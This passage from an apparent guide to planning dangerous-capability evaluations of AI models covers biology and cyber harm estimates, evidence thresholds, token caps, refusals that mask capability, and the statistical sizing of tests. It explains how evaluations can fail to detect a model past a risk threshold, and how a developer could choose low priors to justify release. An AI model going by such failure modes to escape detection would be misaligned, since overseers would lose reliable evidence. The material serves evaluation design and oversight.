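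Similar probabilities can also produce very different values of S. In the earlier biology example, multiplying Parry and colleagues' rise of 0.4 percentage points by $1 trillion per outbreak gave $4 billion. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, 25 times as much. Righetti's rise in probability is only about twice as large, so most of the gap comes from the damage per epidemic, which works out at about $12 trillion in Righetti's estimate. A planner who wants to narrow the range should therefore spend more time estimating how bad an epidemic would be than how often one would happen.

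The cyber estimates rest on a larger but poor historical record. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates damages of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues start from that figure, and every dollar result in their model scales with it. They chose the other inputs themselves as illustrations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a narrower measure, losses reported to the FBI. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference reflects AI progress as a whole, so it would be wrong to enter it as S for one release.

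The record of past attacks is almost no help in assessing the worst ones. A catastrophic attack on the US power grid would need to cause 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack so far, according to a 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe described on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page.

Automated AI research is the hardest row to fill in. Anterola and colleagues don't model its harm, because it has no single route to damage. They base their proposed threshold on the pace of AI progress instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. That difference amounts to roughly 33 million expected deaths. If one release were responsible for a thousandth of those deaths, S would be 33,000 deaths, more than in Righetti's biological estimate. The row should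 include a note that the thousandth is invented and that nobody has a good way to estimate it.

S and K must be in the same unit to compare categories in one budget, which is awkward for harms such as lost privacy or weakened democracy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' severity ratings for ten areas of harm, on a scale with described levels. Ratings like these can show whether a dollar figure leaves out something important, but they can't replace S in the formula.

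### Who the attacker is

Every value of S depends on an assumption about who will misuse the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to commit to this description before testing, as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial.

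Righetti's central estimates are that, without AI, people with doctorates in laboratory biology make up more than half of the expected attempts to create a virus, although there are only about 150,000 of them. With AI help, about two thirds come from the roughly 20 million people with a science or engineering degree. If that's right, an uplift trial for this row should recruit graduates without laboratory training. A trial with experienced biologists would cost more per person and miss most of the added risk.

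Cybersecurity tests are easy to match with the wrong attackers. About 73% of Anterola and colleagues' $67.9 billion total comes from low-skilled crime such as phishing and common malware, but their main measure of capability is the simulated network attack, which is much closer to what a skilled group does. A row that relies on this test should use only the roughly $18 billion from skilled attackers. Phishing needs its own row and test, but Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering.

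A test can also be less relevant to actors with more money or organisation. A state weapons programme already has laboratories and specialists, so a study of novices is weak evidence of how much a model would help it.

### How much evidence a clean result must provide

With these entries, the planner can work out how strong a clean result has to be. Let p be the probability, after testing, that the model has crossed the threshold. Releasing it without extra safeguards has an expected loss of pS, and adding them costs K. Release without them has the lower expected loss, or an equal one, when pS ≤ K. Written as odds, this is

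$$\frac{p}{1-p} \le \frac{K}{S-K}$$

The odds after testing are the prior odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the largest likelihood ratio that still justifies release, which is the required evidence:

$$\tau = \frac{K(1-\pi)}{\pi(S-K)}$$

A smaller τ means that the test has to provide stronger evidence. With π = 0.3, S = 100 and K = 10, τ is 7/27, or about 0.26, so a clean result must be at most about a quarter as likely from a model past the threshold as from one below it. If a dangerous cyber result had raised the prior for this category to 43%, as in the example above, τ would be about 0.15.

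*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule from the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a needless delay, which is (S − K)/K in the symbols used here. If the prior odds are even and a miss causes 100 times the loss of a needless delay, τ is 0.01.

If τ is 1 or more, the developer would release without extra safeguards even before testing. The test can then change the decision only if it gives a dangerous result.

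The two example rows below use invented values of π, K and q for biology, and of π, K and the trial price for cyber. The losses come from the estimates above and assume one year of public release.

| Entry | Novices and known biological agents | Skilled attacks on company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Filter biological requests from all users? | Limit the strongest cyber functions to vetted users? |
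| Attacker | Science graduate working alone | Organised group with experience |
| π | 20% | 50% |
| S | $4 billion to $100 billion | $3.7 billion to $36.5 billion |
| K | $50 million | $500 million |
| One trial | An uplift trial, $1.9 million | An attempt on a simulated network, $20,000 |
| q | 80% | 20% to 60% |
| τ | 0.05 to 0.002 | 0.16 to 0.014 |

The range for q in the cyber row comes from GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, which completed it in six of ten. Even if q is 20%, twenty clean attempts, costing $400,000, would meet the strictest value of τ. In biology, one clean uplift trial gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which isn't enough at either end of the range. The developer would need at least two independent clean trials, or four if S is $100 billion. Keeping the filters on is probably sensible unless they cost far more than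 $50 million.

### Can a developer choose the inputs to get the answer it wants?

Most of these entries are guesses, and a developer who wants to release quickly has a reason to guess low. In the first worked case, lowering π from 0.3 to 0.1 raises τ from 0.26 to 1, which lets the developer release without any evidence. The table's formulas and dollar figures would make these guesses look more rigorous than they are. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact numbers for decisions. In some cases, their human experts estimated increases in ransomware losses over ten times larger than simulated experts did.

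A developer that releases a model without safeguards is still guessing that the risk is acceptable, even if it never wrote down a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks, and every one got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company will tolerate. Many use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance at least lets outsiders see when a company weakens it.

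The developer can therefore write down ranges and the reasons for them before testing starts, then check what the decision would be at each end. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. They differed greatly in how far they widened their ranges when their guesses were far from the group's, and some may have been consistently over- or underconfident. It's therefore safer to combine several people's ranges than to rely on one person's.

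The result can still be useful when the ranges are wide. In the first worked case, if q is 20%, the developer needs seven clean trials. Raising S tenfold increases that only to 17, because each clean trial multiplies the evidence. A range that includes values of τ above and below 1 is a bigger problem, because the choice of default then depends on the guess. Working out how this uncertainty should change the final budget split requires a separate calculation.

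Recording ranges in advance stops a developer from changing its inputs after seeing the results, but not from starting with a low guess for π. People outside the release team could set π instead, or the developer could publish the prior at which its decision would change. With S = 100, K = 10 and ten clean trials at q = 20%, release without extra safeguards has the lower expected loss unless π is above about 51%. Someone who distrusts the developer's 30% can then ask whether their own prior would exceed 51%. They still have to accept S, K and q, and only q can be checked by experiment before release.

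## Set how hard the tasks are and how much each attempt may spend

The design of a test largely determines its detection probability, q. If testers cut attempts off too early or choose tasks of the wrong difficulty, even a model past the threshold may fail every time. Then q is zero and a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence, however many trials the testers run.

This could easily happen in the cyber row above, where twenty clean attempts at the simulated network attack were enough if q was 20%. Since no model in AISI's tests completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, a cap of 10 million would probably make all twenty attempts fail even if the model had the ability, and waste most of the $400,000.

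### What happened when AISI raised the caps

AISI ran six frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI with unusually large token budgets and recorded how their results changed as the budget grew (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The tasks came from five public benchmarks, with up to 100 from each, and each model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts the model learned whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved. During an attempt it could keep submitting new answers, and it summarised its earlier work when the record grew too long.

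| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
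| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains look small mainly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI found that performance on the software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied a lot between models.

On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, a higher cap may add little to a written biology test, although HealthBench covers medicine and the study included no test of dangerous biology. Scoring the best answer in each HealthBench attempt instead of the first raised the success rate by 14 points, but a real user might not know which answer was best.

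For cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues used data AISI had already collected on 71 narrow tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and on the simulated network attack, with a cap of 100 million. In each narrow task, the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. About 8% of these tasks were solved only at 10 million tokens or more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

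The higher cap was affordable. At 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Longer tests cost more, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* mentions frontier evaluations that now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

The cap also changes how capable a model appears. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

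Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. A planner who sets the prior π from a trend in low-budget scores will therefore tend to set it too low. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, found that extra computation mostly led to partial progress rather than finished tasks. None of the plotted models finished any of its longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes. A planner therefore can't assume that the cyber results apply to every kind of agent task.

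### Finding a budget that is large enough

AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which means raising the token cap until the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing. With a lower cap, a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple measure of whether a curve has levelled off. If y is the score in percentage points, they take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and express it as a gain per tenfold increase:

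$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

They treat the remaining growth as weak if g is below 1. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million, g is 2/0.301, or about 6.6, and the tester should raise the cap again. For g to fall below 1, the last doubling has to add less than about 0.3 points. With 355 attempts, that is at most one extra success, so luck can easily decide whether a curve counts as flat.

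By this measure, none of the ten models had levelled off on the narrow cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. On the network attack, two of five had levelled off by 100 million tokens, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, which is reassuring. Mythos Preview's plateau is not reassuring, because the model had already completed most of the steps.

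A plateau can also come from the test software. A time limit, a step limit or poor handling of the model's earlier work can stop progress even when tokens remain. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that a longer budget closed most of the gap between two agent programs on TerminalBench. It recommends setting a principled minimum budget and checking how much the results depend on it. Before trusting a flat curve, a tester should therefore check why the failed attempts ended.

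Some curves may not level off at any budget the tester can afford. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on two simulated networks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, found one in every release period it examined. If there is no plateau, the tester can reasonably set the cap by what the attacker in the row could spend. An organised criminal group can afford much more than $10 per attempt. A clean result then means that the model did not succeed within that budget, and the tester should record it that way.

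AISI also discusses cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This tends to fall as the budget per attempt grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. Its lowest value is a good guide to what an attack would cost. Cost per success is less suitable for ruling out a capability, because some tasks may be solvable only at higher budgets, and the measure is undefined when a test has no successes.

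The time a skilled person would take on a task can suggest a starting point for its token cap. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed against this time. Tokens rose roughly as time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many. But AISI's rough guide, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to billions for a week's, implies a much steeper rise. The tasks also varied a lot around the trend. Setting a cap from either rule without a pilot run would be unwise.

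A tester can run a few pilot attempts at a high cap, note when each one succeeds, and work out what a lower cap would have missed, so the pilot doesn't need separate runs at every budget. METR (2026) warns in a July note on measuring agents that this works only if the model behaves the same way whatever budget it expects. An agent that knows it has a week may plan differently from one that knows it has an hour.

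### One long attempt or several short ones

With a fixed number of tokens, the tester can run a few long attempts or many short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. One billion tokens would allow 500 short attempts or 20 long ones. If every short attempt really had a 5% chance of success, the 500 would almost certainly include a success and would be the better choice.

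An average success rate of 5% can also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. More short attempts would then reveal nothing about the others. The fewest tokens needed to solve a task is linked to how long the task takes a human, which suggests that many long tasks do need more tokens than a short attempt allows.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget. The ten did better once each had about 22,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, or 2.3 million to 3 million on SWE-Bench Pro. At the full budget, ten attempts raised the success rate by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but by only 3 on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one. For long agent tasks, it therefore makes sense to raise the token cap on each attempt before adding more attempts.

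### Refusals can hide ability too

A model that declines to answer scores low for a reason unrelated to its ability. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, and the model scored 63%. Its score rose to 90%, above the 80% threshold, when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct.

These percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. If Astra declined exactly the 16 questions that make up the difference, it got 38 of the remaining 44 right, or 86%. SecureBio also leaves out refused questions when it scores its own tests. This assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be wrong if those were the most specialised ones.

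Counting every refusal as a success gives an upper limit on a model's score, which is most useful when it is low. On OpenAI's test of published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as successes. The threshold was 54%, so refusals can't explain why Astra missed it. A high adjusted score is much weaker evidence, because a model that knew nothing and refused every question would score 100%. We can't tell from the 60-question test whether Astra would have passed if it hadn't refused any questions.

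The tester could check whether refusals lowered a score by running the same questions on a version of the model trained not to refuse. OpenAI used such a version for its Critical biology tests. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting how coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42), but worse at predicting the effects of changes to a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). The extra training may change more than refusals, so it is sensible to take the better of the two results, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

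### Where to place tasks on the scale of difficulty

Even with enough tokens and no refusals, a test can miss a dangerous model because the tasks are at the wrong level. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this with a single scale of danger from 0 to 10. The AI model has a true level, y_t, which the tester can't see, and it always fails tests above that level. For tests at or below y_t, a detection function r(y) describes how likely the tests around level y are to reveal the ability.

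The tester's estimate is the highest level at which the model passes a test. For the estimate to be no higher than y, every test between y and y_t has to miss. The chance of a miss in a very narrow band of width du is 1 − r(u)du, and multiplying these chances across all the bands gives

$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold y\* is therefore 1 − F(y\*). If r is a constant k, this is 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y\*)), which corresponds to 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ for repeated trials.

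Tests below the threshold do not appear in this expression, so no number of them can detect a crossing. The chance of detection also depends on how far past the threshold the model is. With k = 2, the tests detect a model one unit past it 86% of the time, but a model a tenth of a unit past it only 18% of the time. A planner who enters a single q is implicitly assuming a particular distance past the threshold.

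Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with two test suites, one more sensitive than the other. They plot the detection rates but don't state them. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results, so the table uses those values. "Weak" testing means a rate of 0.1. The threshold is 5 except in the last row, and danger rises by one unit per period until it reaches 10. Each cell gives the chance that testing never detects that danger has crossed the threshold, then the average delay, in periods, when it does.

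| Where the testing is | Sensitive suite | Less sensitive suite |
|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 10 | under 0.1%; 0.5 | 8%; 1.5 |
| Even up to 6, weak above | 9%; 0.5 | 41%; 1.3 |
| Weak up to 6, even above | under 0.1%; 1.4 | 12%; 2.2 |
| Even up to 6, weak above, with the threshold at 8 | 82%; 1.0 | 82%; 1.0 |

In the last row, the sensitive suite is no better than the other, because all its advantage is below the threshold. If a suite has no tests near the threshold, the chance of detection stays at zero until the model reaches the next group of tests.

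Bova and colleagues describe two ways that testing fails. The estimate of danger can suddenly fall behind as models improve, and a model can cross the threshold without anyone noticing for a long time when the tests are concentrated below it. Moving all the testing above the threshold doesn't solve both problems. In the third row, a model at level 5 would appear to be at about level 1 on average, so the developer would have little warning that it was close to the threshold.

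They advise dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimated frontier and more severe tests beyond it. Tests near the frontier show how fast models are improving, and the harder ones limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed. A model may fail all the harder tests this year, but they will be ready when a later model can pass them.

A low token cap can undo this balance without anyone noticing. The longest tasks run out of tokens first, so even a suite with tasks at every level can test the hardest levels weakly, as in the second row of the table. Raising the cap can instead make the suite too easy. METR quotes AISI as saying that, without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. The tester then needs harder tasks as well as a bigger budget.

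The model assumes that all danger lies on one scale, that tests are independent and never give false alarms, and that the detection function is known. Bova and colleagues say these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and that detection rates are difficult to work out from published evaluations. The exact percentages matter less than the finding that sensitive testing below a threshold can't make up for weak testing above it.

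### What happens when a tester drops the hardest tasks

The hardest tasks use the most computation, so dropping them is an obvious way to save money. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates dropping them first. The simulation starts from METR's data on software tasks and assumes that models' time horizons double about every seven months and that a task which takes a person twice as long costs twice as much to run. A full evaluation covers every difficulty from tasks the model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time. Each step up in difficulty doubles the cost, so halving the budget removes only about one step from the top of a wide range.

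Bova tests models every three months from 2025 to 2030 and compares when two scoring methods detect a time horizon of about two weeks. The first, a weighted score, adds up success rates, counting harder tasks more. The second, a logistic estimator, fits an S-shaped curve to how success falls as tasks get longer and reads the time horizon from that curve.

With the weighted score, cutting the budget much below the full amount delays detection of the crossing, and may prevent it for the whole period, because the missing tasks would have supplied many of the points needed to reach the threshold. The logistic estimator still detects the crossing at about the right time under large budget cuts, because it estimates performance on the missing tasks from performance on the easier ones.

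This is a good reason to record how long each task takes a person, but the simulation favours the logistic estimator. It generates the results from a logistic curve with a fixed slope, so the estimator is guaranteed to have the right shape. Real data fit such a curve less neatly. In a March note, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

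METR's suite then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, while Bova's threshold is about 290 hours of continuous work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks, the newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A fitted curve can make up for a few missing long tasks, but a developer that wants to rule out a two-week capability needs some tasks much closer to that length.

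### Why depth can matter more than coverage

Suppose a planner has 450 million tokens for three categories. Each has the same inputs as the first worked example, where the fifth clean trial was the first that could change the decision. Suppose also that a model past the threshold succeeds in 20% of attempts when each attempt gets 50 million tokens, and never succeeds with fewer than 30 million. These numbers are invented, but the 30 million minimum matches the network attack.

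| Division of the tokens | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Decisions it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts of 15 million in each category | 1 in all three | None |
| Three attempts of 50 million in each category | 0.51 in all three | None |
| Nine attempts of 50 million in one category | 0.13 in that category | One |

The first division has the most trials but provides no evidence. The second uses an adequate cap but does not reach the required evidence of 0.375 in any category. Only the third could justify releasing the model without extra safeguards in any category. The developer should keep the safeguards in the two untested categories, because it has no evidence to justify removing them.

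Short tests can still be worth running where a dangerous model might pass them. A success at 2 million tokens is at least as worrying as one at 50 million, since it shows that the attack takes little compute. A planner could therefore run short attempts in every category and save the long ones for categories where the short attempts failed and the decision is still open.

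## Size the tests that measure or compare success rates

Once testers have chosen the tasks and the token cap, they have to decide how many questions, attempts or people to pay for. Sometimes a single success is enough to make the decision about a model, but often that decision depends on a rate, such as the share of virology questions the model answers correctly. Testers may want to measure the rate, check whether it is above a pass mark, or find out whether it has risen since the last model. *Power* is the probability that a test of a given size detects a real difference, and testers can calculate it before spending anything. The methods in this section are for tests with both successes and failures, because a test with no successes needs different calculations.

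### How much a score can owe to luck

Suppose a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly. The standard error measures how much that score would typically vary if the tester drew a fresh set of similar questions:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true rate in about 95% of tests. For a score of 80% on 60 questions, the standard error is 5.2 points, so the interval is about 10 points either way. GPT-6 Astra scored about 56% on SecureBio's virology test, which has 322 questions, so the interval is about 5 points either way. Halving an interval takes four times as many questions.

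A pass mark needs more questions than one might expect. If the mark is p₀ and the model's true rate is p₁, the number of questions required is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here α is the chance of a false alarm and β is the chance of missing a real difference. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. It takes 108 questions to show that a model with a true success rate of 90% is above a threshold of 80%, and 471 if its true rate is 85%.

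Reassuring results have to meet the same standard as worrying ones. A tester needs 137 questions to show that a model with a true score of 70% is below the 80% mark. A tester may find no significant difference only because the test was small. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which the tester sets a limit in advance and has to show that the effect lies within it.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* on the work points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A developer usually needs to know accuracy on the wider population, because an attacker won't ask those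 exact 322 questions.

Asking each question several times helps with both, but only up to a point for the wider population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from a researcher at Anthropic, splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

Var(x) is the variation in difficulty between questions, σ² is the average variation between answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, Var(x) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller warns against reducing the variation by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers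 are. In one example, this triples the part of the variance that repetition can't remove.

### Error bars that are too short on small tests

The 1.96 rule assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is a good approximation for thousands of questions, but many tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of results from tests with 3 to 100 questions, using true success rates they had chosen. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain.

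The shortfall at 100 questions is modest, but the failure near 0% and 100% is more serious, because a new dangerous capability usually starts near 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. The other is the Wilson interval, which moves the estimate towards 50% and never collapses to a point:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

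The choice of interval could affect how readers interpret a real result. Astra scored 90% on OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge when refusals counted as correct, and the pass mark was 80%. The standard interval runs from 82% to 98%, entirely above the pass mark. The Wilson interval runs from just under 80% to 95%, so it doesn't quite rule out a true rate of 80%.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with 15 to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. For comparing two models on the same pass-or-fail questions, a method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test's results, because it was almost always overconfident on small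 tests.

None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the scoring. Arawjo found that statistical tests can produce far too many false alarms when they use a language model's raw grades. For ratings on a scale, the risk was worst when the model's agreement with people was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". A planner should set aside money for people to grade a random sample of the answers, at least 15 by Arawjo's rule, and use their grades to correct the model's grades on the rest.

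### Questions that come in groups

Questions often share a source, such as a laboratory protocol or a piece of software. If a model misunderstands the protocol, it may get all the related questions wrong, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for each pair of questions from the same group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

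Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$. The extra term is large when a model tends to pass or fail the questions in a group together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times the ordinary one.

That formula needs results. For planning, statisticians use the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

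$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 60-question test had six questions on each of ten protocols and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 2.5, so the test would give only as much information as 24 independent questions. The interval around a score of 80% would widen from ±10 to ±16 percentage points.

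Repeated attempts at one task also form a group. If difficulty is evenly spread, as Miller assumes, ρ between two attempts at the same task is 1/3. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks make 355 attempts, but the design effect is 2.33, so they give about as much information as single attempts at 152 different tasks.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the design effect against real test results. In one benchmark, which fills templates of school mathematics problems with different names and numbers, ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. This increase was about 3.5-fold, whereas the simple formula predicts 2.8-fold. The 100-template sample had used a large share of the available templates, which made its score unusually stable,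 and a formula that allowed for this was almost exactly right. For software tasks from the same code repository, ρ was only about 0.04, so grouping mattered much less.

When ρ is high, adding questions from the same sources helps very little. Going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. A developer commissioning a biology test should therefore pay for more protocols before more questions about each.

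Correcting for groups afterwards doesn't work well when there are only a few groups. Qiu resampled whole groups to form 95% intervals, and these contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. In such cases, evaluators can use earlier models' results to estimate the effect of grouping. On the software tasks, three earlier systems were enough to predict this effect for a typical new one. This is a good reason to keep the result of every question, though ρ varies between models and may differ for a much more capable one.

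### Whether a model beats its predecessor

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 58.3 on the HealthBench medical test, up from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table has no error bars, so a reader can't tell whether chance alone could explain the increase. The same problem arises when a developer skips tests because a new model looks no better than the last.

If two models answer different questions, the variance of the difference is the sum of their separate variances. If they answer the same questions, the tester can subtract the scores question by question. Both models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the variation cancels out:

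$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

This pairing costs nothing if the developer has kept the older model's results. Miller's formula for the minimum detectable effect δ, the smallest true difference that a test will detect with the chosen power, builds on it:

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

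The term ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models. The other two terms are the variation between repeated answers, divided by the number of answers per question. Solving the formula for the number of questions gives the number needed to detect a given δ.

Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, assuming no variation between repeated answers and an ω² of 1/9. But the example also assumes evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which imply an ω² of 1/12 and therefore 727 questions. In another example, with 198 questions, Miller finds that collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers δ from 13.2 points to 7.5. The table uses the corrected ω² and a σ² of 1/6 for each model.

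| Questions | δ with one answer each | δ with ten answers each | δ with unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 points | 12 points | 10 points |
| 322 | 10 points | 5.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 727 | 6.7 points | 3.5 points | 3 points |

Astra scored 55.8% on the virology test, 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Sol, a related model from the same generation. If each model answered each question once, the test would usually miss a difference of that size. With ten answers per question from each model, the test would have nearly 80% power to detect it. This would cost ten times as much to run but require no new questions. A 60-question test can't reliably detect an improvement of less than 10 points, however many times the models answer each question.

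### How many people an uplift trial needs

The two groups in an uplift trial contain different people, so the tester can't pair the results. Suppose each group has n people, with true success rates p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, and let p̄ be the average of p₁ and p₂.

If the model made no difference, the gap between the groups would have a standard error of √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). The tester declares an effect only when the gap is more than z_{α/2} times this. If the model does help, the gap varies around p₂ − p₁, with a standard error of √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n). For the chosen power, p₂ − p₁ has to exceed the cutoff by z_β of these standard errors. Solving for n gives

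$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

To detect a rise from 20% to 40% with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the numerator is 3.25 and the denominator is 0.04, so the trial needs about 82 people per group. A rise from 10% to 15% requires about 686 per group, mainly because the difference is a quarter as large and the formula divides by its square.

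Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial this way. They expected 18.8% of novices to complete the core steps with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI models. Detecting that difference with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power required about 75 people per group. The actual rates were 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI models. Starting from 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a doubling with 80% power and a two-sided test would take about 400 people per group.

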